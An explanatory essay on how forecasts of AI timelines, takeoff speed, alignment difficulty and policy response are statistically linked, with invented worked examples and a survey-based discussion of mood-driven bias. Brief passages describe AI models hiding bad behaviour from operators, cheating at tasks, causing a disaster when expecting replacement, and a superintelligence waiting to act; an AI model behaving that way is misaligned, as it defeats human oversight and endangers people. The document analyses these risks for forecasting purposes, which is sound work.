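# Linked beliefs: forecasting and planning when timelines, alignment difficulty and policy are not independent

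## What it means for beliefs to be linked

People who study the future of artificial intelligence usually forecast one question at a time: when AI will reach a given level of ability, how much work it will take to make that AI safe, or what governments and companies will do about the risks. But the answer to one question can change the likely answers to the others. If a simple method of building AI turns out to improve quickly with more computing power, for example, AI will reach that level of ability sooner, and it may also mean that nobody understands the resulting systems well and that legislators get little warning.

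Two beliefs are linked when learning that one is true should change the probability a person gives to the other. Links matter because many decisions depend on how likely it is that several things are true together. For example, a foundation considering whether to fund a ten-year research programme wants to know how likely it is that powerful AI will come soon and also be hard to make safe. It cannot calculate that probability from separate forecasts of the two alone.

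### What the beliefs are about

In AI debates, "timelines" means beliefs about how long it will be until AI reaches a stated level of ability, and the estimates depend heavily on the level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even with a fixed definition, framing the question differently can shift the estimate by ten to fifteen years. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives an earlier date for a lower level of ability. Its *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) concerns only the automation of AI research and development. Someone could hold all three dates without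 contradiction, since each refers to a different level.

Takeoff speed is how fast AI improves after it reaches a stated level. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats takeoff as the time between two milestones. The first is an "Automated Coder", which could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project. The second is superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the model, gave a 30% chance that takeoff takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. His forecast doesn't cover when takeoff begins, but in the model's simulations an early start tends to go with a fast takeoff. Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo is not sure that this link is right.

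Alignment difficulty is how much work it takes to make advanced AI reliably do what its makers intend. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the technical side of this the "problem profile", which includes facts such as which kinds of training lead an AI to scheme against its makers. People can discover these facts but not change them. He distinguishes the problem profile from the "competence profile", which is how well civilisation responds to whatever problem it faces. The overall chance of avoiding failure is the probability of each possible problem profile multiplied by the probability of coping if it is the actual one, summed over all the profiles.

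The amount of work alignment needs is easy to confuse with the risk of not finishing it in time. *Understanding how hard alignment is...*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, measures difficulty as the years humanity would need to build aligned AI if it waited until it was more than 95% confident of safety, divided by the years until someone builds general-purpose AI in the world as it is. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the careful route takes twelve years. If general-purpose AI is twelve years away, the ratio is 1. If it is four years away, the ratio is 3, even though the technical problem is the same. Because shorter timelines raise the ratio in this way, a person who used this measure would find a link between the two beliefs that was created by the definition itself. It is clearer to define alignment difficulty as the work needed, and to treat the risk of running out of time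 as a result of difficulty and timelines together.

Carlsmith distinguishes a developer's "capability frontier", the most powerful AI it has built so far, from its "safety range", the most powerful AI it could build safely. Danger comes when the frontier passes the safety range. That can happen because the range grows slowly, as one would expect if alignment is difficult, or because the frontier moves quickly.

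Policy response means what governments and companies will do about AI risk, not what they should do. Someone may think strict limits are wise but very unlikely. Part of the response is what *Paths and waystations in AI safety* calls "capability restraint", the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it.

### Probabilities taken alone, together and on a supposition

An old example from outside AI is the easiest way to explain the probability theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) takes the example from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. The leading man and leading lady of a touring theatre troupe usually eat at the same restaurants. On one night in ten the food is bad. Bad food makes each of them ill with probability 0.8, and on other nights each falls ill with probability 0.1.

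The marginal probability of an event is its probability regardless of what else happens. For the leading lady's illness it is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17, and the leading man's is the same. A joint probability is the probability that several events all happen, or that some happen and others don't. For both actors being ill it is 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.073. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another happens, and it equals the joint probability of both divided by the marginal probability of the event taken as given. If the lady is ill, the probability that the man is ill is 0.073 / 0.17, or about 0.43, compared with his marginal probability of 0.17.

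Two events are independent if learning whether one happened does not change the probability of the other. Only then does their joint probability equal the product of the marginals, which here is 0.17 × 0.17, or about 0.029. A manager who multiplied would expect to lose both stars about once in 35 performances, but would actually lose them about once in 14. The two illnesses are positively correlated, meaning they happen together more often than the product implies. If they were negatively correlated, they would happen together less often than the product implies.

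The bad food is a common cause of the two illnesses. It makes both more likely, so they are linked for anyone who does not know what the food was like, even though neither actor infects the other. Once the manager knows the state of the food, the illnesses are independent. On a bad-food night, the man's probability of being ill is 0.8 whether or not the lady is ill. Reichenbach described this by saying that the common cause "screens off" one effect from the other.

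If a cold is also going round the company, the actors' illnesses stay linked even after the manager knows whether the food was bad, because the cold is a second common cause. The manager also can't be certain that the food was bad just because both actors are ill, since the probability is about 0.88.

### An example with three beliefs

The same structure fits beliefs about AI. The numbers below are invented. Nobody has measured them, and their merit is that anyone can check the sums. There are three beliefs and one possible common cause:

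- S, short timelines: AI that can do all the work of AI research arrives within five years.
- H, hard alignment: making that AI reliably do what its makers intend takes a very large amount of work.
- W, weak policy response: governments and companies put no serious limits on its development before it arrives.
- K, the common cause: progress comes from a simple recipe that scales fast.

Real people hold views roughly like this. Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, listed nine questions that bear on AI catastrophe and suspected that many people's answers to them are correlated. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers argue, thought one idea could produce pessimism about timelines, takeoff speed, alignment difficulty and the chance of coordination. The idea is that current research will reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost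 everything a person can) by default and with little warning. Others dispute the direction of some of these links, but the example assumes that K pushes all three beliefs the same way.

Let K have probability 0.5. If K is true, each of S, H and W has probability 0.8, independently of the other two. If K is false, each has probability 0.2, again independently. The marginal probability of S is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and H and W have the same marginal probability. Someone who reported only marginals would give 50% for each, just as they would for three independent tosses of a fair coin.

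The links appear in the joint probabilities. The probability that S and H are both true is 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.34, whereas it would be 0.25 if they were independent. Dividing this by the marginal probability of S gives the probability of H given S, P(H|S) = 0.34 / 0.5 = 0.68.

Learning S raises the probability of K from 0.5 to 0.8, because S is four times as likely with K as without it. The probability of H is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Short timelines are evidence for K, which makes H more likely, but they don't themselves make alignment harder in this example. Learning H as well as S raises the probability of K to about 0.94 and that of W to about 0.76. Someone who already knew that K was true would put H at 0.8, and learning S wouldn't change that.

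The correlation between S and H measures the strength of the link on a scale from −1 to 1. For two yes-or-no propositions, it is the joint probability minus the product of the marginals, divided by the square root of P(S) × (1 − P(S)) × P(H) × (1 − P(H)). Here, this gives (0.34 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.36. A correlation of 0 would mean no link, and 1 would mean that S and H are always true or false together.

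For all three beliefs at once the sums run as follows.

| How many of S, H and W are true | If K is true | If K is false | Overall, K unknown | If the three were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.512 | 0.008 | 0.26 | 0.125 |
| Exactly two | 0.384 | 0.096 | 0.24 | 0.375 |
| Exactly one | 0.096 | 0.384 | 0.24 | 0.375 |
| None | 0.008 | 0.512 | 0.26 | 0.125 |
| At least one | 0.992 | 0.488 | 0.74 | 0.875 |

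Linking the beliefs raises the chance that everything goes wrong together from 0.125, the figure we get by multiplying the marginal probabilities, to 0.26. It also lowers the chance that at least one thing goes wrong, from 0.875 to 0.74.

The marginal probabilities fix the average number of statements that are true. Three beliefs at 0.5 each give an average of 1.5, whether or not they are linked. A positive link makes the bad outcomes more likely to occur together. Because the average stays the same, worlds with more bad outcomes must be balanced by worlds with fewer, so probability shifts from worlds where one or two of the statements are true to worlds where all three or none are. If the link were perfect, "all three" and "at least one" would be the same event, with probability 0.5.

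Which of these numbers matters depends on what a catastrophe would require. Someone who ignores the links underestimates the risk if catastrophe requires S, H and W together, and overestimates it if any one of them would be enough. The errors can be much larger when there are more conditions.

The example leaves out direct effects. For instance, a strict law might delay the AI itself, which would link W to S whatever the truth about K.

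### Other things called "correlated beliefs"

The links in the table are part of one person's view of the facts, but survey researchers use almost the same words for a pattern across many people. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements and found two clusters. Those who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people overstate catastrophic risks and that humans can always switch off a misbehaving AI. The other cluster expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe. The sample is small, about a tenth of those Field invited. The timelines question asked when respondents wanted general AI built, not when they expected it, so the clusters provide little evidence about how forecasts of the date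 relate to other beliefs.

Beliefs can be linked within each person without being correlated across people, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a thousand people all accept the invented table. Each answers "50%" on S, on H and on W, so a survey finds no correlation because everyone gives the same answers. Now suppose that half of them become certain of K and the other half become certain that K is false. The first half answers 80% to all three questions and the second half answers 20%, so the survey shows a perfect correlation. But each person's beliefs about S and H are no longer linked, since anyone who is certain about K learns nothing about H from S. One participant in the LessWrong discussion said that their own answers went together because a single underlying model produced most of them.

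Beliefs can also be linked through shared evidence. Newspapers that all rely on one press agency will tend to agree, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) recreated this situation in a laboratory. Participants estimated a hidden number from the reports of four computers. In one round the underlying signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best estimate was their average, 7.75. One group saw those four signals. Another group saw the 12 and its average with each of the other three signals: 10.5, 11 and 6.

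Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows the average of two numbers and one of the numbers can work out the other. But the second set of reports averages 9.88 if taken at face value, because the 12 is included in all four. The hidden number in that round was 10, so the mistaken method happened to give a closer estimate. Over many rounds the method is not biased up or down, but its estimates depend too heavily on the shared source's report. On average, participants double-counted that source, although most individuals corrected for it either fully or hardly at all.

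Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes it as a type of double-counting. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies the idea to a person who treats an AI's agreement with their own judgement as independent support when both judgements rest partly on the same information. If the information doesn't overlap, the assumption of independence is correct. The term also applies when someone multiplies three linked probabilities of 0.5 to get a joint probability of 0.125.

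Forecasts of AI progress are easy to double-count because they can rely on the same data. The AI Futures Project starts its timeline for the Automated Coder from METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, and METR has made a simpler extrapolation from the same measurements. A reader who shortened their timelines once for each forecast would count METR's data twice.

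## Deciding which beliefs are linked, and in which direction

In the invented example, the common cause K made short timelines, hard alignment and a weak policy response all more likely. People who study AI disagree about whether real facts are linked this way. Some think short timelines make a fast takeoff more likely, and others think they make it less likely. They disagree similarly about alignment and governments.

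To decide whether two beliefs are linked, it helps to name a mechanism, such as a common cause or a direct effect of one event on the other. The mechanism also gives the direction of the link. Often several mechanisms push in opposite directions, and the overall direction then depends on which is strongest.

### Timelines and takeoff speed

Kokotajlo argues that timelines depend mainly on training requirements, meaning how much computing power it takes to train AI of a given ability. If the requirements are low, developers reach the first milestone soon and have little further to go to superintelligence. If they are high, both stages take longer. Low training requirements therefore lead to both short timelines and a fast takeoff. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, makes a broader version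 of this argument. If each improvement in AI is difficult, expensive or slow, timelines and takeoff are both longer.

The note gives another reason to expect this pattern. AI could speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or helping to manufacture more of them. Some of these processes work faster than others, and AI will probably automate the faster ones earlier. A takeoff in the near future would therefore come mostly from better software, while a later one would be more likely to depend on chip production.

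Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described an effect in the opposite direction in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That requires AI to be useful enough to transform the economy before superintelligence exists. Such AI would also help AI researchers, so their work would speed up earlier, and later milestones would arrive sooner.

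In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a published exchange about the essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a very abrupt takeoff, objected to the claim that a slow takeoff means a larger impact sooner. He accepted that the impact comes earlier relative to the date of superintelligence. But that date isn't fixed, and people who expect a slow takeoff usually think AI's large effects are further from today. He thought that, on a graph of both views, the slow line would start to rise a little before the fast line peaked, and would itself peak later.

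Some invented numbers show what each of them holds fixed. Suppose research advances by 4 units a year until AI is good enough to speed it up, and by 8 units a year after that. Takeoff is the time from the start of this speed-up to superintelligence.

| Case | Units until AI speeds up research | Further units to superintelligence | Years until AI speeds up research | Years of takeoff | Years until superintelligence |
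|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Every step is twice as hard | 32 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| AI speeds up research earlier | 8 | 12 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Every step is twice as hard, but spare computing power raises the later speed to 32 units a year | 32 | 8 | 8 | 0.25 | 8.25 |

The first two rows illustrate Kokotajlo's argument about training requirements, with the longer wait going with the slower takeoff. The first and third rows illustrate Christiano's argument. The total distance is 20 units in both, but in the third row takeoff lasts three times as long and superintelligence arrives a year sooner. Yudkowsky objects that people who expect a slow takeoff tend to think superintelligence is further off, as in the second row, rather than the same total distance away.

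Both effects can be real, and Kokotajlo has accepted both. Which matters more depends on what the forecaster is unsure about. Short timelines are evidence for a fast takeoff if the forecaster is mainly unsure how hard advanced AI is to build, but for a slow takeoff if they are confident about that and don't know how early AI will begin to help researchers.

The AI Futures Project built a positive link into its model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the project's account of the December 2025 version, measures the link with a ratio called b. AI multiplies the speed of AI research by a factor that grows as AI improves, and b is the time this factor takes to double divided by the time its previous doubling took. If b is 0.7, each doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. If b is above 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. The calculation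 starts once AI has fully automated AI research, and it counts only improvements in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

The takeoff model in *AI 2027*, a scenario the project published in April 2025, had a b of about 0.7. The new model's median is 1.2, at which each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Still, b is below 1 in 38% of simulations. It is below 0.7 in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those that produce a "superhuman coder" in 2027. A superhuman coder is an AI as productive as a leading project's coding staff would be if every coder were as good as the best one, worked thirty times faster and had thirty copies.

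A b below 0.7 is therefore about twice as common in the early simulations as in all of them. By Bayes' rule, simulations with a b below 0.7 are also about twice as likely as the average one to produce a superhuman coder in 2027. The link is far from perfect, since about two-thirds of the early simulations have a higher b. These percentages don't give the length of takeoff in months, which also depends on growth in computing power and the automation of coding, both of which the calculation of b leaves out.

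The project gives two reasons for the difference between 17% and 35%. Some of the model's parameters increase the effect of automation both before and after the superhuman coder is developed, so a high value shortens both periods. The modellers also specified a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at research taste. Because this correlation is an input to the model, the simulations cannot count as evidence for it. The two percentages don't show how much each reason contributes to the difference.

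Kokotajlo himself has a doubt about the link. If timelines are long, companies will have accumulated vast amounts of spare computing power by the time AI reaches the first milestone, and the methods that get there may use it wastefully. Part of him therefore expects a late takeoff to be extremely fast, as in the last row of the table above. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* applies the same idea to short timelines, which could bring a slower takeoff because there may be less spare computing power now than there will be later.

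Readers discussing the December forecast found an effect in the opposite direction. One reader changed a setting that governs progress towards the Automated Coder, and the simulated takeoff lengthened from 2.7 years to more than four. Another suspected that this was only because takeoff had started later, when companies were adding computing power more slowly, and tested this by delaying the Automated Coder to around the start of 2040 in two ways. Takeoff lasted four years and two months both times, which supports the explanation, although the second reader thought other features of the model might also play a part.

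Kokotajlo's argument is about the total amount of computing power, whereas this effect depends on how fast that total grows. The two arguments are compatible, because a late takeoff could begin with a very large stock of chips that is growing slowly. The model cannot show which is stronger. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on takeoff than on timelines, and in December 2025 he expected arguments about how to model takeoff to matter more over the following year than new data.

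The project's dates have since moved earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter again. A forecaster can move a date like this without changing any view about the link. But an earlier date gives anyone who accepts the positive link a reason to expect a faster takeoff, and anyone who thinks spare computing power matters most a reason to expect a slower one.

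### Timelines and alignment difficulty

Short timelines leave less time to prepare. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that this matters even if AI does most of the alignment research, because the AI needs time too. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared a really good alignment team that has years to work and plenty of computing power with a mediocre team that its company rushes and treats as an afterthought. He thought the probability of catastrophe would be 20 percentage points higher with the mediocre team.

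Forethought lists further advantages of a longer wait. More people will be working on safety by then, and they will know more. Takeoff will probably be slower too. This would help because many safety plans use trusted, weaker AIs to monitor and train stronger ones, and those plans work less well if abilities increase quickly.

These arguments concern the risk of not finishing. They don't show that short timelines add to the work itself, since both of Alexander's imaginary teams face the same technical problem.

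One argument that does concern the amount of work points the other way, linking short timelines to easier alignment. Forethought suggests that the current approach to building AI may be unusually safe. Developers first train today's models on human writing, which gives the models a deep understanding of human values and makes it relatively easy to train them later to act on those values. An AI that had learned everything by trying to win strategy games such as StarCraft would not start with that understanding. If superintelligence comes soon, it is more likely to come from the current approach.

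Both sides can be right, because superintelligence that arrives early can be easier to align and still carry more risk. Suppose that safety researchers complete 2 units of work a year, and that alignment takes 10 units with the current approach and 16 with whatever replaces it. If superintelligence arrives in four years through the current approach, the researchers will have done 8 units, 2 fewer than they need. If it arrives in ten years through the later approach, they will have done 20, 4 more than they need.

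Much of the apparent dispute about this pair comes from mixing up two quantities, the risk of AI taking control from humans and the work needed to align it. Someone who says that short timelines are bad for alignment usually means the risk, while someone who replies that today's models are easy to align is talking about the work. Forethought combines the two views. It thinks that longer timelines probably mean a lower overall risk of takeover, but calls the safety of the current approach the most convincing consideration against that conclusion.

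There is also real disagreement about how much work alignment will take. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones. If he is right to worry, success with today's models is weak evidence about how much work aligning a superintelligence would take, even if developers build it in much the same way. Alexander finds the evidence from current models mixed, because they seem surprisingly friendly but many already cheat at their tasks.

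In the invented example, a simple recipe makes AI arrive early and also makes it hard to align. Some people in alignment debates similarly think that intelligence may have a small, simple core that researchers could work out largely from first principles, and that alignment would be harder if so. To weigh this view against the argument about the current approach, a forecaster has to ask what would make AI arrive soon. Short timelines suggest that alignment will take less work if the cause is more training of models like today's, but more work if it is the discovery of a simple core.

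Another proposed link is between alignment difficulty and takeoff speed. If researchers can learn little about large systems from small experiments or theory, research on making AI more capable and research on making it safe would both advance slowly for each hour of effort. If they can learn a lot this way, both would advance quickly. On this view, a faster takeoff goes with easier alignment.

This kind of link makes extreme combinations rarer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fast takeoff leaves time for 2 units of alignment work and a slow one for 8, while easy alignment takes 1 unit and hard alignment takes 6. Both takeoff speeds are equally likely, as are both difficulties. Only a fast takeoff with hard alignment ends in failure. The probability of that combination is 25% if takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are independent, and zero if a fast takeoff always comes with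 easy alignment.

The link can also raise the estimated probability of failure. If easy alignment takes 3 units and hard alignment takes 10, only a slow takeoff with easy alignment ends in success. The probability of failure is then 75% under independence and 100% under the perfect link. In both examples, the link moves the estimate further from 50%.

### Progress and the policy response

The most obvious link is between short timelines and a weak policy response, because legislation takes time. Forethought describes a scenario in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027. In that scenario, governments have made only limited use of AI by then, the US government has made no major investment in safety research, and no binding international agreement covers the most powerful systems. If that automation comes in 2035 or 2045 instead, officials will have had years to get used to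 AI.

A slower takeoff would also help institutions by giving them earlier warning of each problem. They would be more likely to have AI still under human control to help them work out a response. Forethought expects this to help most with dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent if they saw them coming. It ranks catastrophic risks first, ahead of extreme concentrations of power.

But governments may not use the extra time unless something frightens them. Christiano expected weaker AI to change the world so much that most people would be alarmed before extremely powerful AI arrived. Yudkowsky doubted that alarm would produce the measures safety researchers want. He pointed to Covid, which alarmed the whole world. The American drug regulator still kept to its leisurely pace, and rich countries didn't hurry to build more factories once they had most of their own vaccines.

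Yudkowsky's doubt applies whether takeoff is fast or slow. He also questioned whether a smaller warning would come first. A year before the attacks of 11 September 2001, there was no similar attack that killed a tenth as many people and got a tenth of the attention. If there was a smaller precedent, the world's reaction to it was disproportionately small compared with its reaction in 2001. A series of minor AI accidents might therefore change policy very little, while one large accident might change it a great deal.

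Alexander gives a 50% chance to what he calls a warning shot, a disaster or near-disaster that makes people as scared of AI as they were of Covid in March 2020. It must happen while humans can still stop an AI that wants to eliminate them. An AI might cause such a disaster if it controlled something important while it was still erratic, or if it expected its developers to replace it soon and preferred a poor chance of success to none. But if people are slow to give AI control of dangerous systems, superintelligence could appear inside a laboratory first, and it would probably be clever enough to wait. A fast takeoff makes that outcome more likely, so it reduces the chance of a warning shot.

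His forecasts of a pause in AI development show how much he thinks time and alarm matter. He gives a 15% chance that the United States and China would agree on a good pause if the United States decided today that it wanted one and opened negotiations. He gives about a 40% chance of such an agreement before the point of no return, even though this forecast doesn't assume that the United States wants a pause. The longer period allows time for a disaster, a growing sense that AI is becoming too powerful too quickly, or a change of government in Washington. He thinks negotiations would go against the political instincts of the Trump administration.

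Rapid progress can push policy in both directions, because it leaves less time for laws and treaties but can also alarm people into wanting them. Legislators' attention is easier to observe than their willingness to act. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for AI regulation in the United States, and on 30 September Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. The hearing is evidence that the warnings reached some legislators, but it did not impose the serious limits on development that W refers to in the invented example.

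Policy can also affect timelines directly. Alexander thinks a good pause could gain 20 to 50 years. He gives a 50% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034, assuming no international pause. His unconditional probability should be lower if there is any real chance of a pause before 2034 that delays this level of AI. Readers who compare his date with someone else's need to know whether the other forecast makes the same assumption.

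Alexander's estimate of the risk of catastrophe shows why the direction of these links matters. He had put the risk of AI wiping out humanity at 20% before he considered a pause realistic. He noted that, given a 40% chance of a pause, the obvious correction would be to lower the risk to 12% (60% of 20%). That calculation assumes that a pause would certainly prevent catastrophe, and that a pause is equally likely whether or not the world would otherwise be heading for one.

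Alexander rejected both assumptions. Longer timelines and more warning shots make a pause more likely, but they also make successful alignment more likely, so many of the worlds with a pause would have been relatively safe anyway. He also thinks a pause would mostly postpone the danger. His estimate ended up a few points below 20%, and he rounded it back to 20%.

Alignment difficulty and the policy response may have a link of their own, through the same warnings. If alignment is hard, AI may misbehave in public more often, and governments may react more strongly. Hard alignment would then make a weak response less likely, the opposite of the invented example. But this depends on what makes alignment hard. Yudkowsky describes an early AI that partly understands its situation and avoids actions its operators would detect as bad, and he expects the operators to conclude that it is well behaved.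 A problem like this could be very hard to solve and still never alarm a government.

A forecaster can also create a link by asking only about worlds that meet some condition. When Forethought estimated how good the future would be if AI did not take over, one of its questions covered only worlds that had already avoided extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes. Those dangers are probably harder to handle when timelines are short, so surviving them on short timelines is stronger evidence that a society is competent. Short timelines may go with weak institutions across all worlds, but among the worlds that survive, this link is weaker and could even reverse.

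In the table below, a plus sign means that a mechanism makes the two statements more likely to be true together, and a minus sign means less likely.

| Pair | Mechanism | Sign | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines and fast takeoff | AI is easy to build, so every stage is short | + | Kokotajlo; Forethought |
| Short timelines and fast takeoff | AI automates the fastest ways of improving itself earlier | + | Forethought |
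| Short timelines and fast takeoff | In a slow takeoff, AI speeds up research earlier | − | Christiano; Yudkowsky disputes the comparison |
| Short timelines and fast takeoff | Spare computing power accumulates during a long wait | − | Kokotajlo, tentatively; *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* |
| Short timelines and hard alignment | The current approach to AI is unusually safe | − | Forethought, as one consideration |
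| Short timelines and hard alignment | Intelligence has a simple core that is hard to align | + | Some people in alignment debates |
| Short timelines and unfinished alignment work | Researchers have less time | + | Forethought; *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* |
| Fast takeoff and hard alignment | Research effort pays off quickly in both capability and safety | − | Some people in alignment debates |
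| Short timelines and weak policy response | Governments have less time to prepare | + | Forethought; Alexander |
| Short timelines and weak policy response | Rapid progress alarms people into acting | − | Alexander, as one route to a pause; Yudkowsky doubts that alarm leads to useful action |
| Short timelines and weak policy response | A pause would delay the AI | + | Alexander |
| Fast takeoff and weak policy response | Fewer warnings come before the danger | + | Christiano; Forethought |
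| Hard alignment and weak policy response | Visible misbehaviour prompts limits | − | An inference from Alexander's account of warning shots |

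## Telling a real link from a general mood

Each link in the table above has a proposed mechanism. But a person's answers can also lean the same way simply because that person is gloomy or cheerful about AI in general. Letting mood link the answers is the opposite mistake to treating linked beliefs as independent, and it can distort a forecast just as badly.

Suppose short timelines, hard alignment and a weak policy response each have a probability of 0.5. Someone who judged all three by a single general sense of whether things will go badly would also put the probability of all three happening together at 0.5. If the three are independent, the right figure is 0.125, so that estimate is four times too high. Even with the links in the invented example, it is almost double the right figure.

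Two familiar biases work in a similar way. The halo effect is when one good or bad belief about a person or brand leads someone to think well or badly of their other qualities. Mood affiliation means responding to an argument based on how it affects the mood around an issue rather than on its merits. Heninger suspects that a more specific bias affects beliefs about AI, and calls it a "general factor of doom".

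### The general factor of doom

Heninger's nine questions go beyond timelines and takeoff to include how fragile good values are, whether small alignment failures will come before catastrophic ones, and how hard it is to design and enforce good rules for AI research. He suspects that many people start with an overall sense of how likely catastrophe is and derive their answers from it. He would have them answer each question separately, combine the answers into several possible futures, and then work out the probability of catastrophe.

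This is good advice if it means judging each question on its own evidence, but then combining the answers as though they were independent would be correlation neglect again.

Heninger accepts that some of the answers should be correlated, but notes that people disagree about which ones. For example, someone might separate the questions about whether advanced AI is simple to build from those about whether aligning anything is hard, and expect correlations within each group but not between the two. Given this disagreement, he would be surprised if the answers to all nine questions were correlated, and would take that as a sign of a general factor. The people he has in mind have detailed arguments and describe plausible futures, but he is suspicious because they concentrate on so few futures, and because those futures are bad, or good, in nearly every respect.

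Heninger said he had no good evidence that the answers are correlated, only a vague impression. Prior beliefs can distort such impressions. In *Seeing What You Believe or Believing What You See?*, Xiong, Stokes and colleagues (2022) asked people to estimate correlations from scatterplots. Each person saw the same data twice, once with the axes labelled "X" and "Y" and once with real names such as environmental regulations and air quality. People who believed the named things were strongly related overestimated the correlation by about 0.1, and those who believed they were unrelated underestimated it by about as much. An observer who expects pessimists to be pessimistic about everything could likewise overestimate how correlated their answers are.

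Heninger also did a spot check, using a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. He compared three pairs of answers:

- the year by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance, and the chance that technological progress would be ten times faster two years after it arrived;
- the chance of human-level AI within twenty years, and the chance that AI vastly smarter than humans would follow within two years;
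- the chance of human-level AI within ten years, and the chance of human extinction through loss of control over it.

Heninger saw no correlation in any of the pairs. This is some evidence against a general mood among machine learning researchers, but his suspicion was about AI safety researchers, who may think differently. He was also unsure whether the respondents had several detailed models of the future or no model at all.

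The main reply to Heninger is that several of these beliefs should be strongly linked. In the LessWrong discussion of Heninger's essay, Kokotajlo argued that timelines, takeoff speed and the probability of catastrophe should be heavily correlated, partly because short timelines and a fast takeoff both leave less time to prepare and correct mistakes. He was a little surprised that people's views weren't more correlated.

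Richard Korzekwa agreed that one underlying view could explain pessimism about many of the nine questions. But he listed four other beliefs that often accompany it and that it doesn't obviously explain:

- a warning shot would not improve anyone's behaviour at all;
- somebody will put vast resources into building advanced AI even if others make a serious effort to prevent it;
- narrow AI, which can do only particular tasks, has almost no strategic importance;
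- the cost of computing power will keep falling roughly on trend.

Expecting AI to arrive suddenly is a reason to doubt that governments will coordinate in time, but not a reason to think they are incapable of coordinating. Korzekwa thought part of the list could come from a broader view that it is hard to align anything, including institutions and civilisations. Kokotajlo broadly agreed that these four beliefs should be only mildly correlated with views on timelines and takeoff. He suggested measuring the correlation to find out how much bias there is.

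Another participant, leogao, answered all nine questions and was pessimistic overall, giving a probability of extinction above 90% if nobody solves alignment. But leogao did not expect teaching an AI a system of values to be hard, and thought good rules for AI research would be relatively easy to design, leaving enforcement aside. A general mood would have made those two answers pessimistic as well. leogao attributed the correlations among the other answers to an underlying model, and the two exceptions make that explanation easier to believe, although they come from only one person.

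### The climate experts

Heninger got the idea from a survey about geoengineering, which is deliberate intervention in the climate system to counter the effects of climate change. In *Climate experts' views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change*, Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger (2019) surveyed 723 climate negotiators and scientists from 153 countries (Future Earth, *How do climate experts think about geoengineering?*, 2019). Experts who expected severe global damage and had little confidence in current efforts to cut emissions were more opposed to geoengineering than their colleagues. Heninger thought this was backwards, since people who expect a disaster should be more willing to consider other ways of preventing it. He guessed that general pessimism about the climate was producing all three answers.

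Dannenberg recalls in *The future of geoengineering* that the researchers had expected the opposite result, and that they found it when they looked at what each expert predicted for their own country. Experts who predicted large damages at home were more open to geoengineering.

Experts who expected very negative consequences for the world were 17 or 18 percentage points less likely to support more research on geoengineering, while those who expected such consequences for their own country were 18 to 24 points more likely to support it. The researchers estimated the two effects together and adjusted for age, training, national income and other characteristics. They counted "I don't know" as a lack of support.

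Experts who gave the gloomiest answer to both questions were therefore about as likely to support the research as experts who gave it to neither. If a general mood had determined all the answers, the experts who were gloomy about both should have been the most opposed to the research.

The experts' views about their own countries also reflected real differences between the countries, so mood can't explain everything. Those from countries where economists project larger losses from warming tended to expect worse consequences at home and were more likely to support the research. But everyone who answered the global question was judging the same planet, so mood could have had more influence on those answers.

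A consistent expert could be pessimistic about the world and oppose geoengineering. The best-known proposal is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles fall out within about a year, so somebody would have to keep replacing them, and stopping abruptly would put immense stress on the climate. An expert who doesn't trust governments to keep their promises would expect emissions to stay high and the damage to be severe, and would also have good reason to doubt that governments could run such a programme safely for decades.

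The survey provides some support for this explanation. Experts with more confidence in countries' climate pledges were more likely to support geoengineering research, by 13 to 15 percentage points for each step on a four-point scale. But a generally cheerful outlook would produce the same pattern, so this result can't show which explanation is right.

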